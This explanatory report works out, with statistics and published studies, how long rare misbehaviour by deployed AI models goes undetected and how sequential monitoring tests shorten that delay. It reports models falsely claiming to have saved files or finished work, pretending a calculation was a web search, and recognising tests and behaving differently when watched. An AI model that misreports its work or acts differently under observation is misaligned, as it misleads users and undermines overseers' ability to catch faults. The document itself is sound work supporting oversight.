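# How long misbehaviour in deployed AI models goes undetected, and how much harm it does meanwhile

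## What lies between a model's first misbehaviour and its correction?

An AI model in public use can misbehave so rarely that its operator takes days or weeks to find out. The operator learns of a rare fault mainly by reading samples of the model's output, and most samples contain few bad cases or none. Until the operator has seen enough bad cases to recognise the fault, the model goes on serving people and the harm continues. Fairly simple statistics give an estimate of how long this lasts and how many people the fault affects.

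Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day. That is modest compared with the scale of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which has more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). With that many users, 10 million conversations would be about one a day for every hundred of them. A grader, which can be a person or a second AI model, checks a random 5% of the service's conversations for misbehaviour and catches 80% of the true cases among them. In one of every 200,000 conversations, or 50 a day, a new version of the model tells the user that it has saved a file when it has not. The grader reads two or three of those conversations a day and flags about two. How long will the operator take to detect the problem, how long to fix it, and how many people will have lost a file by then?

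The model's exposure is the number of conversations it handles in a given time, here 10 million a day. The misbehaviour rate is the share of conversations in which it misbehaves (one in 200,000). The graded fraction is the share of conversations that a grader reads (5%), and the grader's sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour cases it flags among those it reads (80%).

### From launch to correction

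The timeline starts at launch, or at whatever later change introduces the fault, such as new standing instructions or a new tool. If the 50 daily harmful cases arrive evenly through the day and night, the first comes after about half an hour on average, and nobody at the company knows of it. The grader reads 5% of cases and flags 80% of the harmful ones it reads, so it flags 4% of all harmful cases. On average, it reads its first harmful case after nearly ten hours and flags its first, the twenty-fifth to occur, after twelve.

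A single flag is weak evidence of new misbehaviour, because graders also flag some harmless conversations by mistake. The share of harmless conversations they flag is the false-flag rate. Some flags therefore come in even when nothing new is wrong, at what statisticians call the baseline rate. To avoid investigating every flag, the operator sets a threshold for the evidence in advance. The signal is the moment the evidence crosses that threshold, and detection latency is the time from the first occurrence of the misbehaviour to the signal.

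After the signal, someone reads the flagged conversations and works out whether they share a cause. Someone with the authority then decides on a correction, such as returning to the previous model, filtering the output or changing the model's instructions. Engineers then apply the correction to the running service. The response lag is the time from the signal until the correction takes effect.

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA list steps for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents: analysis of evidence, then mitigation and shutdown, then a check that containment holds before the agents resume work. The harm can stop before the diagnosis is complete, though. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a Google Cloud article on analysing risks to software services, Sachto (2022) points out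 that going back to an earlier release often restores service much faster than building a repaired one. The root cause remains, but it no longer affects users. An operator with a sound earlier model can therefore return to that model before investigating the cause.

Detection latency is mostly a matter of statistics. It depends on exposure, misbehaviour rate, graded fraction, sensitivity, baseline rate and threshold, and a team can shorten it only by changing one of these. Response lag depends on organisation: who is on duty, who may withdraw a product, and whether anyone has rehearsed doing it. The intervention itself can be very quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of models on the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to reach the decision.

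The boundary between the two intervals is a little unclear in practice. Sachto counts time to detection until a human learns of the problem, so a logging system that takes five minutes to ingest its data adds five minutes to every alert. Her examples also add half an hour for staff who have too many noisy alerts to deal with. That is an organisational delay, but it comes before anyone has begun to respond.

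### Counting rare cases

A rate of one in 200,000 means an average of 50 cases a day over many days, but the number on any one day can differ. This rate is realistic for current models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured extremist content at 0.1 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5 and 4.6 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4. The example's rate, 0.5 per 100,000 conversations, lies between them. Some other faults were much more common in GPT-5.4, up to 110 per 100,000 replies for disallowed sexual content.

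When each case is very unlikely and independent of the others, the number of cases in a day follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k cases is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. The grader in the example flags an average of two true cases a day. It will flag none on 13.5% of days, exactly one on 27%, and five or more on about 5%. An operator who decides the model is fine after one day with few or no flags will often be wrong.

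This scatter causes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a signal when the misbehaviour rate has not risen, and a missed detection is a real rise that produces no signal in the period examined. If mistaken flags average one a day and the operator raises the alarm on any day with four or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 53 days. When the new fault adds its two flags a day, the average rises to three, but the operator still misses the fault on 65% of days and takes just under three days on average to reach a signal. With the same flags, the operator can shorten that wait only by accepting more false alarms. Lowering the threshold to three flags cuts the average wait to about 1.7 days, but false alarms then come every twelve or thirteen days on average.

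Assuming only one mistaken flag a day is optimistic, because with 500,000 conversations graded a day it means a false-flag rate of one in 500,000.

Even an audit of hundreds of thousands of replies can miss a fault that is causing people to lose files. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 replies from real GPT-5.4 traffic, and assumed they would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% overall risk of missing one. Under those assumptions, the audit could rule out only new types that occur in more than 0.00286% of replies, or roughly one in 35,000. The fault in the example is nearly six times rarer. It would appear three or four times in a sample of that size, and ten or more times in only about one in 300 such samples.

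### Harm as a product

The harm accumulation rate is harm per unit of time: exposure times misbehaviour rate times the average severity of a case. Multiply it by the length of time the fault is live and the result is the total:

**total harm = exposure × misbehaviour rate × severity × (detection latency + response lag)**

If each user who loses a file loses an hour of work, the example service destroys 50 hours of work a day. The four-flag threshold takes three days to reach, and if the operator then takes two days to respond, 250 people lose a total of 250 hours. The grader has flagged about ten of them, and the other 240 hear nothing unless the operator goes back through its logs. Responding a day sooner spares 50 people, the same number as detecting the problem a day sooner, so an operator with a slow approval process may gain more from fixing that than from a better grader.

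Reliability engineers have used a similar formula for years. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, writes the expected annual loss from a risk at a software service as (time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 / days between failures) × the percentage of users affected. His result is in minutes of bad service a year and includes how often the failure recurs. The harm identity instead covers a single episode and counts cases weighted by severity, which suits a fault that spoils only one conversation in 200,000. Brown warns that the inputs usually come from intuition and experience, and he recommends aiming only for the right order of magnitude. This warning applies even more here, because an operator does not know the misbehaviour rate until well after the fault has begun.

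The identity in this form rests on three shaky assumptions. The first is that the misbehaviour rate is constant. Williams and colleagues found that rates often changed more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions account for part of this. The second is that exposure is constant, but a new product gains users, and a cautious operator may first release a new model to a small share of them. The third is that cases are independent, which the Poisson arithmetic behind the detection latency requires. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to draw out a bad reply. If one such query spreads among users, cases will arrive in bunches, and a daily average will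 describe them badly.

### Why tests before release leave rare failures to be found in use

Developers test their models before release, and a fault they catch then harms nobody, but the tests are often too small to catch rare faults. Jones and colleagues note that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test of 1,000 conversations, which the live service handles in nine seconds, has a 0.5% chance of containing even one case of the example fault.

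To forecast misbehaviour from a small test, Jones and colleagues estimate, for each query, the probability that a reply will contain the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is far too low for the behaviour to show up in a single try. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Such forecasts can help in deciding what to worry about, but a tenfold error could mean expecting 50 people to be affected each day when the true number is 500.

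Williams and colleagues instead made the test resemble real use. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the identifying details, had the new model write the next reply and graded the results. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates tracked the rates after release well (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the simulation of GPT-5.4 badly underestimated one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering may remove. Limited sample size is harder to overcome. In their own illustration, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has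 only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, though it would happen every day in the example service.

Models can also tell tests from ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every kind of conventional test as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seem to explain most of the difference. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Making tests of this recognisable kind larger would not help with that. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from ordinary use, with rates of test recognition close to those for real traffic.

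### What monitoring is for, and what it lacks

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest account of monitoring AI systems after deployment. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. It says monitoring should confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs, and find unexpected consequences of using the system in a new setting. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A model's false claim to have saved a file would come under functionality, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended.

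Participants reported gaps at nearly every point between the first case and the correction. Reading conversations costs money, and some participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring for that reason, in which case the graded fraction is near zero. Reliable labels for true cases often come late or not at all. User complaints may not make up for this, because participants expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy, and users may not know that they can report a problem.

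Participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without a baseline rate and a threshold, an operator has no defined signal, so its detection latency depends on when somebody happens to become worried. The workshops did not settle how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The same uncertainty applies to the monitoring window, the period or amount of use over which an operator watches a model before deciding to expand, keep or withdraw it.

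One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others asked who is responsible for fixing the problem. These remarks, taken from workshop notes, show what practitioners find missing, but Rao and colleagues did not measure how many organisations lack a plan or how many days of delay this causes. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a later meeting of more than 400 people, still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

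## How much use must be observed before a given misbehaviour rate shows?

Some kinds of misbehaviour should never happen, and a single confirmed case is enough to start an investigation. For these, the operator needs to know how many conversations to examine before a case is likely to turn up. If the model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the probability that n independent conversations contain no cases is (1 − p)^n. When p is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−np), so the chance of finding a case depends only on np, the expected number of cases in the sample.

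A sample of 200,000 conversations contains one case of the example fault on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. For that share to fall to 5%, e^(−np) has to equal 0.05, which makes np 2.996. Rounding gives the rule of three:

**conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one case ≈ 3 / misbehaviour rate**

For the false claim about a saved file, this comes to 600,000 conversations. An operator that wants a 99% chance replaces the 3 with 4.6 and so needs about 50% more data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They note that a fault needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled conversations.

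### From conversations to days

The formula assumes that somebody reads every conversation and recognises every case. The grader in the example flags only 4% of all cases, so each conversation served is worth 0.04 of a fully examined one. The service's 10 million conversations a day therefore amount to 400,000 effective conversations. With exposure counted per day:

**days needed ≈ 3 / (misbehaviour rate × exposure × graded fraction × sensitivity)**

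| Misbehaviour rate | Effective conversations needed | Conversations served | Time in the example service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750,000 | 1.8 hours |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 15 million | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 75 million | 7.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 750 million | 75 days |

The first flag for the example fault arrives after half a day on average, but it sometimes takes longer, so the 1.5 days includes a margin. Smaller services need much more time. A service that grades all of its 10,000 conversations a day with the same sensitivity collects 8,000 effective conversations a day. It needs 75 days to have the same chance of detecting a fault that occurs once in 200,000 conversations.

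One flag is often not enough to recognise a pattern. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2022), a set of course notes on counting rare events, tabulates the Poisson limits needed to calculate how large a sample must be to show several cases. For a 95% chance of at least two cases, the sample must contain 4.74 on average, rising to 6.30 for at least three and 15.7 for at least ten. The example service gets two flags a day, so a team that wants three flags before it acts should allow just over three days, and one that wants ten should allow nearly eight. Williams and colleagues could rule out only new faults above one in 35,000 with their audit of GPT-5.4, largely because they required ten cases. The rule of three would have given a limit of one in 233,000.

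Cases that arrive in bursts make all these windows less reliable. Suppose the 50 daily cases came in bursts of 100 at random times, averaging one burst every two days. The misbehaviour rate would be the same, but a window of 1.5 days would show no flags 48% of the time instead of 5%.

### What a clean window rules out

An operator can also use the rule of three in reverse. If n effective conversations have produced no case, the misbehaviour rate is probably below 3/n. More exactly, if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no case in those n conversations would be less than one in twenty.

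One clean day in the example service rules out rates above one in 133,000 in this sense, so up to 75 cases a day could still be happening. A clean week lowers the bound to one in 933,000, or about eleven cases a day. Thirty clean days lower it to one in 4 million, and no amount of further observation would bring it to zero.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave this warning to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It advised using the rule of three, 3/n, for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3%. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk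 of error (0.05 for 95% confidence). The paper uses this formula to plan a trial of protection against hearing loss caused by the cancer drug cisplatin. Up to 31% of patients given the drug lose hearing. If seven patients in a row keep their hearing, the trial can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. At the scale of an AI service, the exact formula and the rule of three give almost the same limit.

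Drug trials show how weak the bound can be. *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, generally recommends that 1,500 people take a drug before approval if it is for long-term treatment of a condition that does not threaten life. A side effect that none of them suffers could still affect almost one patient in 500. The FDA accepts this and expects some risks to emerge only when tens of thousands or millions of people use the drug.

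Whether a bound is low enough depends on what the operator is worried about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a drug trial with 3,000 patient-years of follow-up and no cases of liver failure. The rule of three puts the rate below one per 1,000 patient-years. But if liver failure normally occurs once in 100,000 patient-years, the trial has only ruled out an increase of a hundredfold or more. If the drug made liver failure ten times more common, a trial of that size would still have a 74% chance of showing no cases.

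The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound as a conservative estimate may backfire when the number goes into later predictions or decisions. A new model with one clean day has a bound thirty times higher than an old model with thirty clean days, because the operator has watched it for less time. An operator that treated the bounds as estimates would always favour the old model.

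Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution (a statement of which rates were plausible beforehand) and updates it with the data. They want the prior to include what people already know, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. After one clean day in the example, two standard neutral priors give average estimates of one in 400,000 and one in 800,000, or 25 and 12.5 cases a day. Evidence from earlier models could narrow the range, but a prior centred tightly on the last model's rate could hide a real change. Williams and colleagues report that extremist content became roughly eighteen times more common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

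### When the misbehaviour already has a baseline rate

Much misbehaviour already occurs sometimes in the old model, so the operator wants to know whether it is more frequent in the new one. A single flag is almost no evidence of an increase, and even a large ratio can arise by chance. The McGill notes give the example of two cases of childhood leukaemia near a Canadian nuclear station, where 0.57 were expected from provincial rates. That is three and a half times the expected number, but chance alone would produce two or more cases in 11% of such comparisons.

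Let b be the baseline rate per effective conversation and d the excess that the new model adds. In n effective conversations the baseline produces bn cases on average, and the count typically strays from this average by about √(bn), its standard deviation. The excess adds dn cases. As the sample grows, the excess grows in proportion to n and the scatter only in proportion to √n, so a large enough sample will eventually separate them. If the excess has to be k times the scatter, then dn = k√(bn), and solving for n gives:

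**effective conversations needed ≈ k² × baseline rate / excess²**

For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the excess, k is about 3.3 and k² about 10.8. (The formula holds when the excess is small beside the baseline. With no baseline, the rule of three applies.)

Suppose the old model already falsely claimed to have saved a file in one of every 20,000 conversations, or 500 times a day. The new version adds 50 cases a day, so as many additional people lose files each day as in the original example. The grader's daily flags rise from 20 to 22. To detect this rise, the operator needs about 21.6 million effective conversations, or 54 days, compared with 1.5 days without a baseline. If the excess were twice as large, the wait would fall to roughly a quarter, about two weeks. If instead the baseline were ten times as high, the wait would be ten times as long, about a year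 and a half.

Baselines in current models can be far higher than this. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 claimed to have completed work it had not done in 259 of every 100,000 replies. If the operator counted false claims about saved files only as part of that broad category, and each reply stood for one conversation, the extra 50 cases a day would take more than seven years to show. They would show sooner with a grader that checks specifically for false claims about saved files, because its baseline would be much lower, but the operator must already suspect the fault to set up such a check. Harmless conversations flagged by mistake also raise the baseline.

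The calculations so far assume that the baseline is known. An operator that has to measure it needs more data, because that measurement also varies by chance. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, from Columbia University, gives a common rule of thumb for the sample size needed in each of two groups being compared. It is 16 times the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), divided by the squared difference between the logarithms of the two means. For rare events and small changes, this reduces to 16 × b / d² in each group. In the example, that means 80 days with each model, and the usual version of the rule leaves a 20% chance of missing the excess.

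More data cannot separate the new model's effect from drift in the baseline. In the example, the new model raises the rate by 10%, but a change in users' habits during the 54 days could raise it by the same amount, and the count would not show which had happened. This is a serious worry because Williams and colleagues observed drift within single deployments. Running both models at the same time on randomly divided traffic would remove the drift common to both from the comparison.

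### Observing a model before users do

In everything described so far, the operator learns about the fault while it is harming users. Deployment simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues tested, lets the developer do some of the observing before release. The developer randomly samples user messages from recent conversations, cuts each conversation off after the sampled message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The developer then finalises the grader's instructions for every known kind and counts the cases. The resulting rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real traffic, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

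The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The example fault is right at that limit. It would probably be harder to find than its rate suggests, because the researchers had to leave out conversations with file attachments.

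For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13. Across all the tracked categories, including forms of deception, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

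The rate itself was harder to forecast. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the old rate was already a good forecast. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. For example, it forecast 198 false statements about tools per 100,000 replies, when the previous model's rate was 65 and the observed rate was 207.

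The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2. The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in what users asked, and traced most of the error to the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live service.

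People outside the company can attempt a rougher version. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. Errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tools and multi-step work, a category in which they put false claims of completed work. A sample of that size would also have only a 39% chance of containing the example fault even once.

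### Planning a window on a forecast rate

It is safer to calculate the monitoring window from the lowest rate the operator would want to act on than from the forecast rate, which may be too high. Suppose a simulation predicts one case in 200,000 and the operator plans 1.5 days of monitoring. OpenAI reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is lower by that factor, the chance of seeing a case falls from 95% to 86%. If it is ten times lower, the chance is 26%, and the operator will probably take the absence of cases as good news while five people a day lose their files.

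If the forecast is too low, the window will instead be more than long enough to reveal the behaviour, but the operator will accept more of it than planned. In the example service, a window planned for calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 would last about ten and a half hours, and the operator would expect some 75 cases in that time. At the observed rate there would be about 1,550. Live grading would expose the mistake quickly, with about six flags in the first hour where the forecast implied one every three and a half hours. The operator can use those early flags if it has set a threshold suited to repeated checks. It should not grade fewer conversations because the forecast was low.

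Forecasts are least suitable as baselines. For false claims of completed work, the simulation predicted 281 per 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4's real rate was 259. The forecast was excellent by the study's standards, but its 8.5% error is nearly as large as the 10% rise that took 54 days to detect in the example above. GPT-5.2's measured rate of 256 would have been a better baseline.

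## How can live traffic be tested continuously without too many false alarms?

An operator that grades live traffic gets new evidence every hour and wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because its false-alarm rate, usually 5%, holds only if the operator fixes the amount of data in advance and tests once. If the operator tests each day's flags separately at the 5% level, a model with no new problems will cause a false alarm every 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%.

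Pooling all the data since launch before each test makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, because each day's total shares most of its data with the day before, but it does not stop them. In a simulated school trial of a treatment with no effect, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a 19.5% chance of a false positive after ten tests of the growing data and 37.6% after 100. The chance approaches 100% as the data grows without limit, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments. The running result keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

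*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common way of monitoring AI graders, which is to compare a grader's scores with human ones over a rolling window and repeat the test with every new observation. On streams where nothing changed, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time. On streams that contained a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

Statisticians have several remedies, and the choice depends mainly on when the fault could have begun.

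### When the model may be faulty from launch

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two specific hypotheses: that flags arrive at the baseline rate, and that they arrive at some particular raised rate. After each graded conversation the operator updates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the raised rate explains the data. For rare flags it is very nearly

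**log-likelihood ratio ≈ flags × ln(raised rate / baseline rate) − conversations × (raised rate − baseline rate)**

If, as before, the grader also flags one harmless conversation a day by mistake, the false claims about saved files raise the number of flags from one a day to three. Each flag adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the total, and each day of grading subtracts 2. A day with no flags lowers the total by 2, and a day with three raises it by 1.30.

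The test has two thresholds. The operator raises the alarm at the upper one, accepts the model as healthy at the lower one, and keeps grading in between. If α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and β the accepted risk of missing the fault, the upper threshold is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower is ln(β/(1 − α)). With both risks at 5%, these are 2.94 and −2.94.

The average length of the test is roughly the distance the total has to travel divided by its average daily movement:

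**expected days if the fault is present ≈ ((1 − β) × upper threshold + β × lower threshold) / average daily gain**

This gives 2.65 / 1.30, or about two days. If the model is healthy, the total falls by 0.90 a day on average and the test takes about three days. A fixed-length test with the same two error risks would need just over five days. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that, when observations are independent, no test with the same error risks needs less data on average than the SPRT under either hypothesis.

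The average gain in evidence per graded conversation when the fault is present is called the information per observation, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is measured in nats, the unit of evidence used with natural logarithms. Here, 500,000 conversations a day provide 1.30 nats in total, or 0.0000026 nats each.

The SPRT's weakness is that the operator must name the raised rate in advance. If the fault added only half a flag a day instead of two, the total would fall by 0.35 a day on average and the test would probably declare the model healthy. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the maximised version, MaxSPRT, which avoids the choice. It compares the baseline with whichever raised rate best fits the data so far. If the baseline predicts μ flags and the operator has seen c, the log-likelihood ratio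 for a rate r times the baseline is (1 − r)μ + c × ln r. This is largest at r = c/μ, so the statistic becomes

**MaxSPRT statistic = μ − c + c × ln(c / μ)**

when c is above μ, and zero otherwise. The operator signals when the statistic reaches a critical value, or stops without a signal when μ reaches a limit set beforehand. For a 5% false-alarm risk, the critical value is 3.47 if surveillance ends at 10 expected flags and 3.95 if it ends at 100.

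With one mistaken flag expected a day, those limits are 10 days and 100 days. Nine flags in the first three days give a statistic of 3.89, which is enough to trigger a signal under the 10-day limit. By Kulldorff and Silva's exact calculations, a test with that limit detects a tripled rate 98.9% of the time, after 2.45 days on average. So not knowing the size of the fault delays detection by perhaps half a day. With the 100-day limit, the average time to detect a tripled rate rises only to 2.92 days, and the chance of catching a 50% rise goes up from 28% to 98%, though catching it takes a month on average.

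The ten-day version would signal on a single flag if it came within about 17 minutes of launch. Kulldorff and Silva find that the operator does better to wait for at least three flags, however high the test statistic is. Giving up those very early alarms lets the test use a lower critical value afterwards, which for the tripled rate shortens the average wait to 2.31 days and raises the chance of detection. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six flags. US vaccine surveillance runs this test weekly.

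### Spending a false-alarm budget

A team that reviews flags at set times can use alpha spending instead. The team fixes a total false-alarm risk, decides in advance how much of it to use at each review, and derives each review's threshold from that amount. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) works through a vaccine example whose arithmetic also applies to AI models. Suppose a new model handles a third of the traffic, so that each flag has a one-in-three chance of coming from it if it is no worse than the old model. The team accepts a total false-alarm risk of 5% and allows up to half of that, 2.5%, at the first review, when four flags have arrived. Three or more of the four would come from the new model by chance 11.1% of the time, which is over the limit. All four would do so 1.2% of the time, so the team raises an alarm only if all four come from the new model.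 By the second review there are seven flags in all, and the team raises an alarm if at least five come from the new model. The total false-alarm risk across the two reviews is 4.9%.

If one of the four flags behind an alarm later turns out to have come from the old model, the alarm was based on evidence that arises by chance 11% of the time. Silva and Maro propose setting the thresholds in advance so that they remain valid after the largest number of such corrections the team expects.

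Teams also have to choose whether to use more of their false-alarm budget early or late. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares two schedules for five looks at the data. Pocock's requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires very strong evidence at first and a p-value below about 0.04 at the end. A clinical trial may have good reason to save its budget for the final analysis. Using more of it early makes more sense for a model already serving the public, because monitoring is easy to extend and a large fault does harm while the team waits. Kulldorff and Silva make the same argument for drugs: once a surveillance system is running, extra months of data cost little, and detecting a problem sooner protects even people outside the system.

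### Tests that remain valid at any time

Unlike alpha spending, tests built on e-values don't need a plan for the looks at the data. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that nothing new is wrong. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false.

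For the file-saving fault, the gambler's money triples with every flag and shrinks by 86% over a day of grading with no flags. (The money is the SPRT's likelihood ratio before taking the logarithm.) By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α under the null hypothesis. An operator that signals when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often it checks and however long it continues. If the fault is there from launch, the signal comes after about 2.6 days on average.

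The gambler can also split the initial stake among bets on faults of different sizes, because a weighted average of e-values is itself an e-value (*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, 2026). With four equal stakes, the best bet alone has to reach at most 80 instead of 20, which delays the signal by at most about a day. Such tests tend to be cautious. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that a mixture uses part of its error budget on effect sizes that never occur, so it rarely comes near the threshold when nothing is wrong, and this caution weakens detection.

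Technology companies have begun to adopt these methods. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) applies them to new software versions at Netflix. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a test from this family within single conversations, where evidence builds up turn by turn.

### When the fault begins later

All of these tests start at launch and assume that any fault was present from the beginning. Many faults arise later, from an update, a new tool or a change in what users ask for. Suppose the file-saving fault appears after 30 healthy days. By then the gambler has lost almost everything, and the log-likelihood ratio is about −27. The gambler would need more than three weeks to win the money back and reach 20, and 50 people a day would lose files in the meantime.

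E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure of 1954, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

**new score = max(0, old score + log-likelihood ratio of the latest observation)**

The score stays near zero while the model is healthy. When the fault begins, the score climbs from there, however long the healthy period lasted. The operator raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold b.

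A CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so no operator can hold the lifetime risk of one to 5%. The operator can instead control the mean run length to a false alarm, which is the average number of observations before one occurs when nothing is wrong. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), a review of the field, gives a guarantee that a threshold of b makes this mean at least e^b. To allow an average of at most one false alarm in γ observations, the operator can set b to ln γ.

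A rule such as "signal on any day with four flags" is a type of control chart, an older method that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories and that uses only the latest data. If the daily rule requires six flags, it raises a false alarm about once in four and a half years and takes twelve days on average to detect the file-saving fault. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms takes about five days, because it combines evidence from several moderately bad days, while the daily rule counts each day separately.

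### How short the delay can be

In 1971 Lorden proved a limit on the delay of any detector. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable average delay, for a fault that begins at the worst moment, approaches

**delay ≈ ln(mean run length to a false alarm) / information per observation**

CUSUM attains the limit. George Moustakides later proved that, for independent observations with known rates, CUSUM with the right threshold is exactly optimal by Lorden's worst-case measure at any run length. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition. To keep false alarms down to one in γ observations, a detector has to collect about ln γ nats of evidence before it signals, and each observation after the change supplies a fixed average amount.

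Suppose flags double from 1 to 2 per 10,000 graded conversations, which in the example service means from 50 to 100 a day. The operator allows one false alarm per billion graded conversations, or one in about five and a half years. The information per conversation is

0.0002 × ln(0.0002 / 0.0001) + 0.9998 × ln(0.9998 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.0000386 nats.

The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.72. Dividing the two gives a delay of about 537,000 graded conversations, or just over a day if 500,000 are graded daily.

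Each conversation gives very little information on average, because nearly all are unflagged and an unflagged conversation reveals almost nothing about the rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* considers monitoring text token by token instead (a token is a word or part of one). An ideal observer who knew whether each token was part of a hallucination would gain about 4.6 nats of information per token, some 120,000 times as much as from a conversation here, and would detect the start of a hallucination almost at once.

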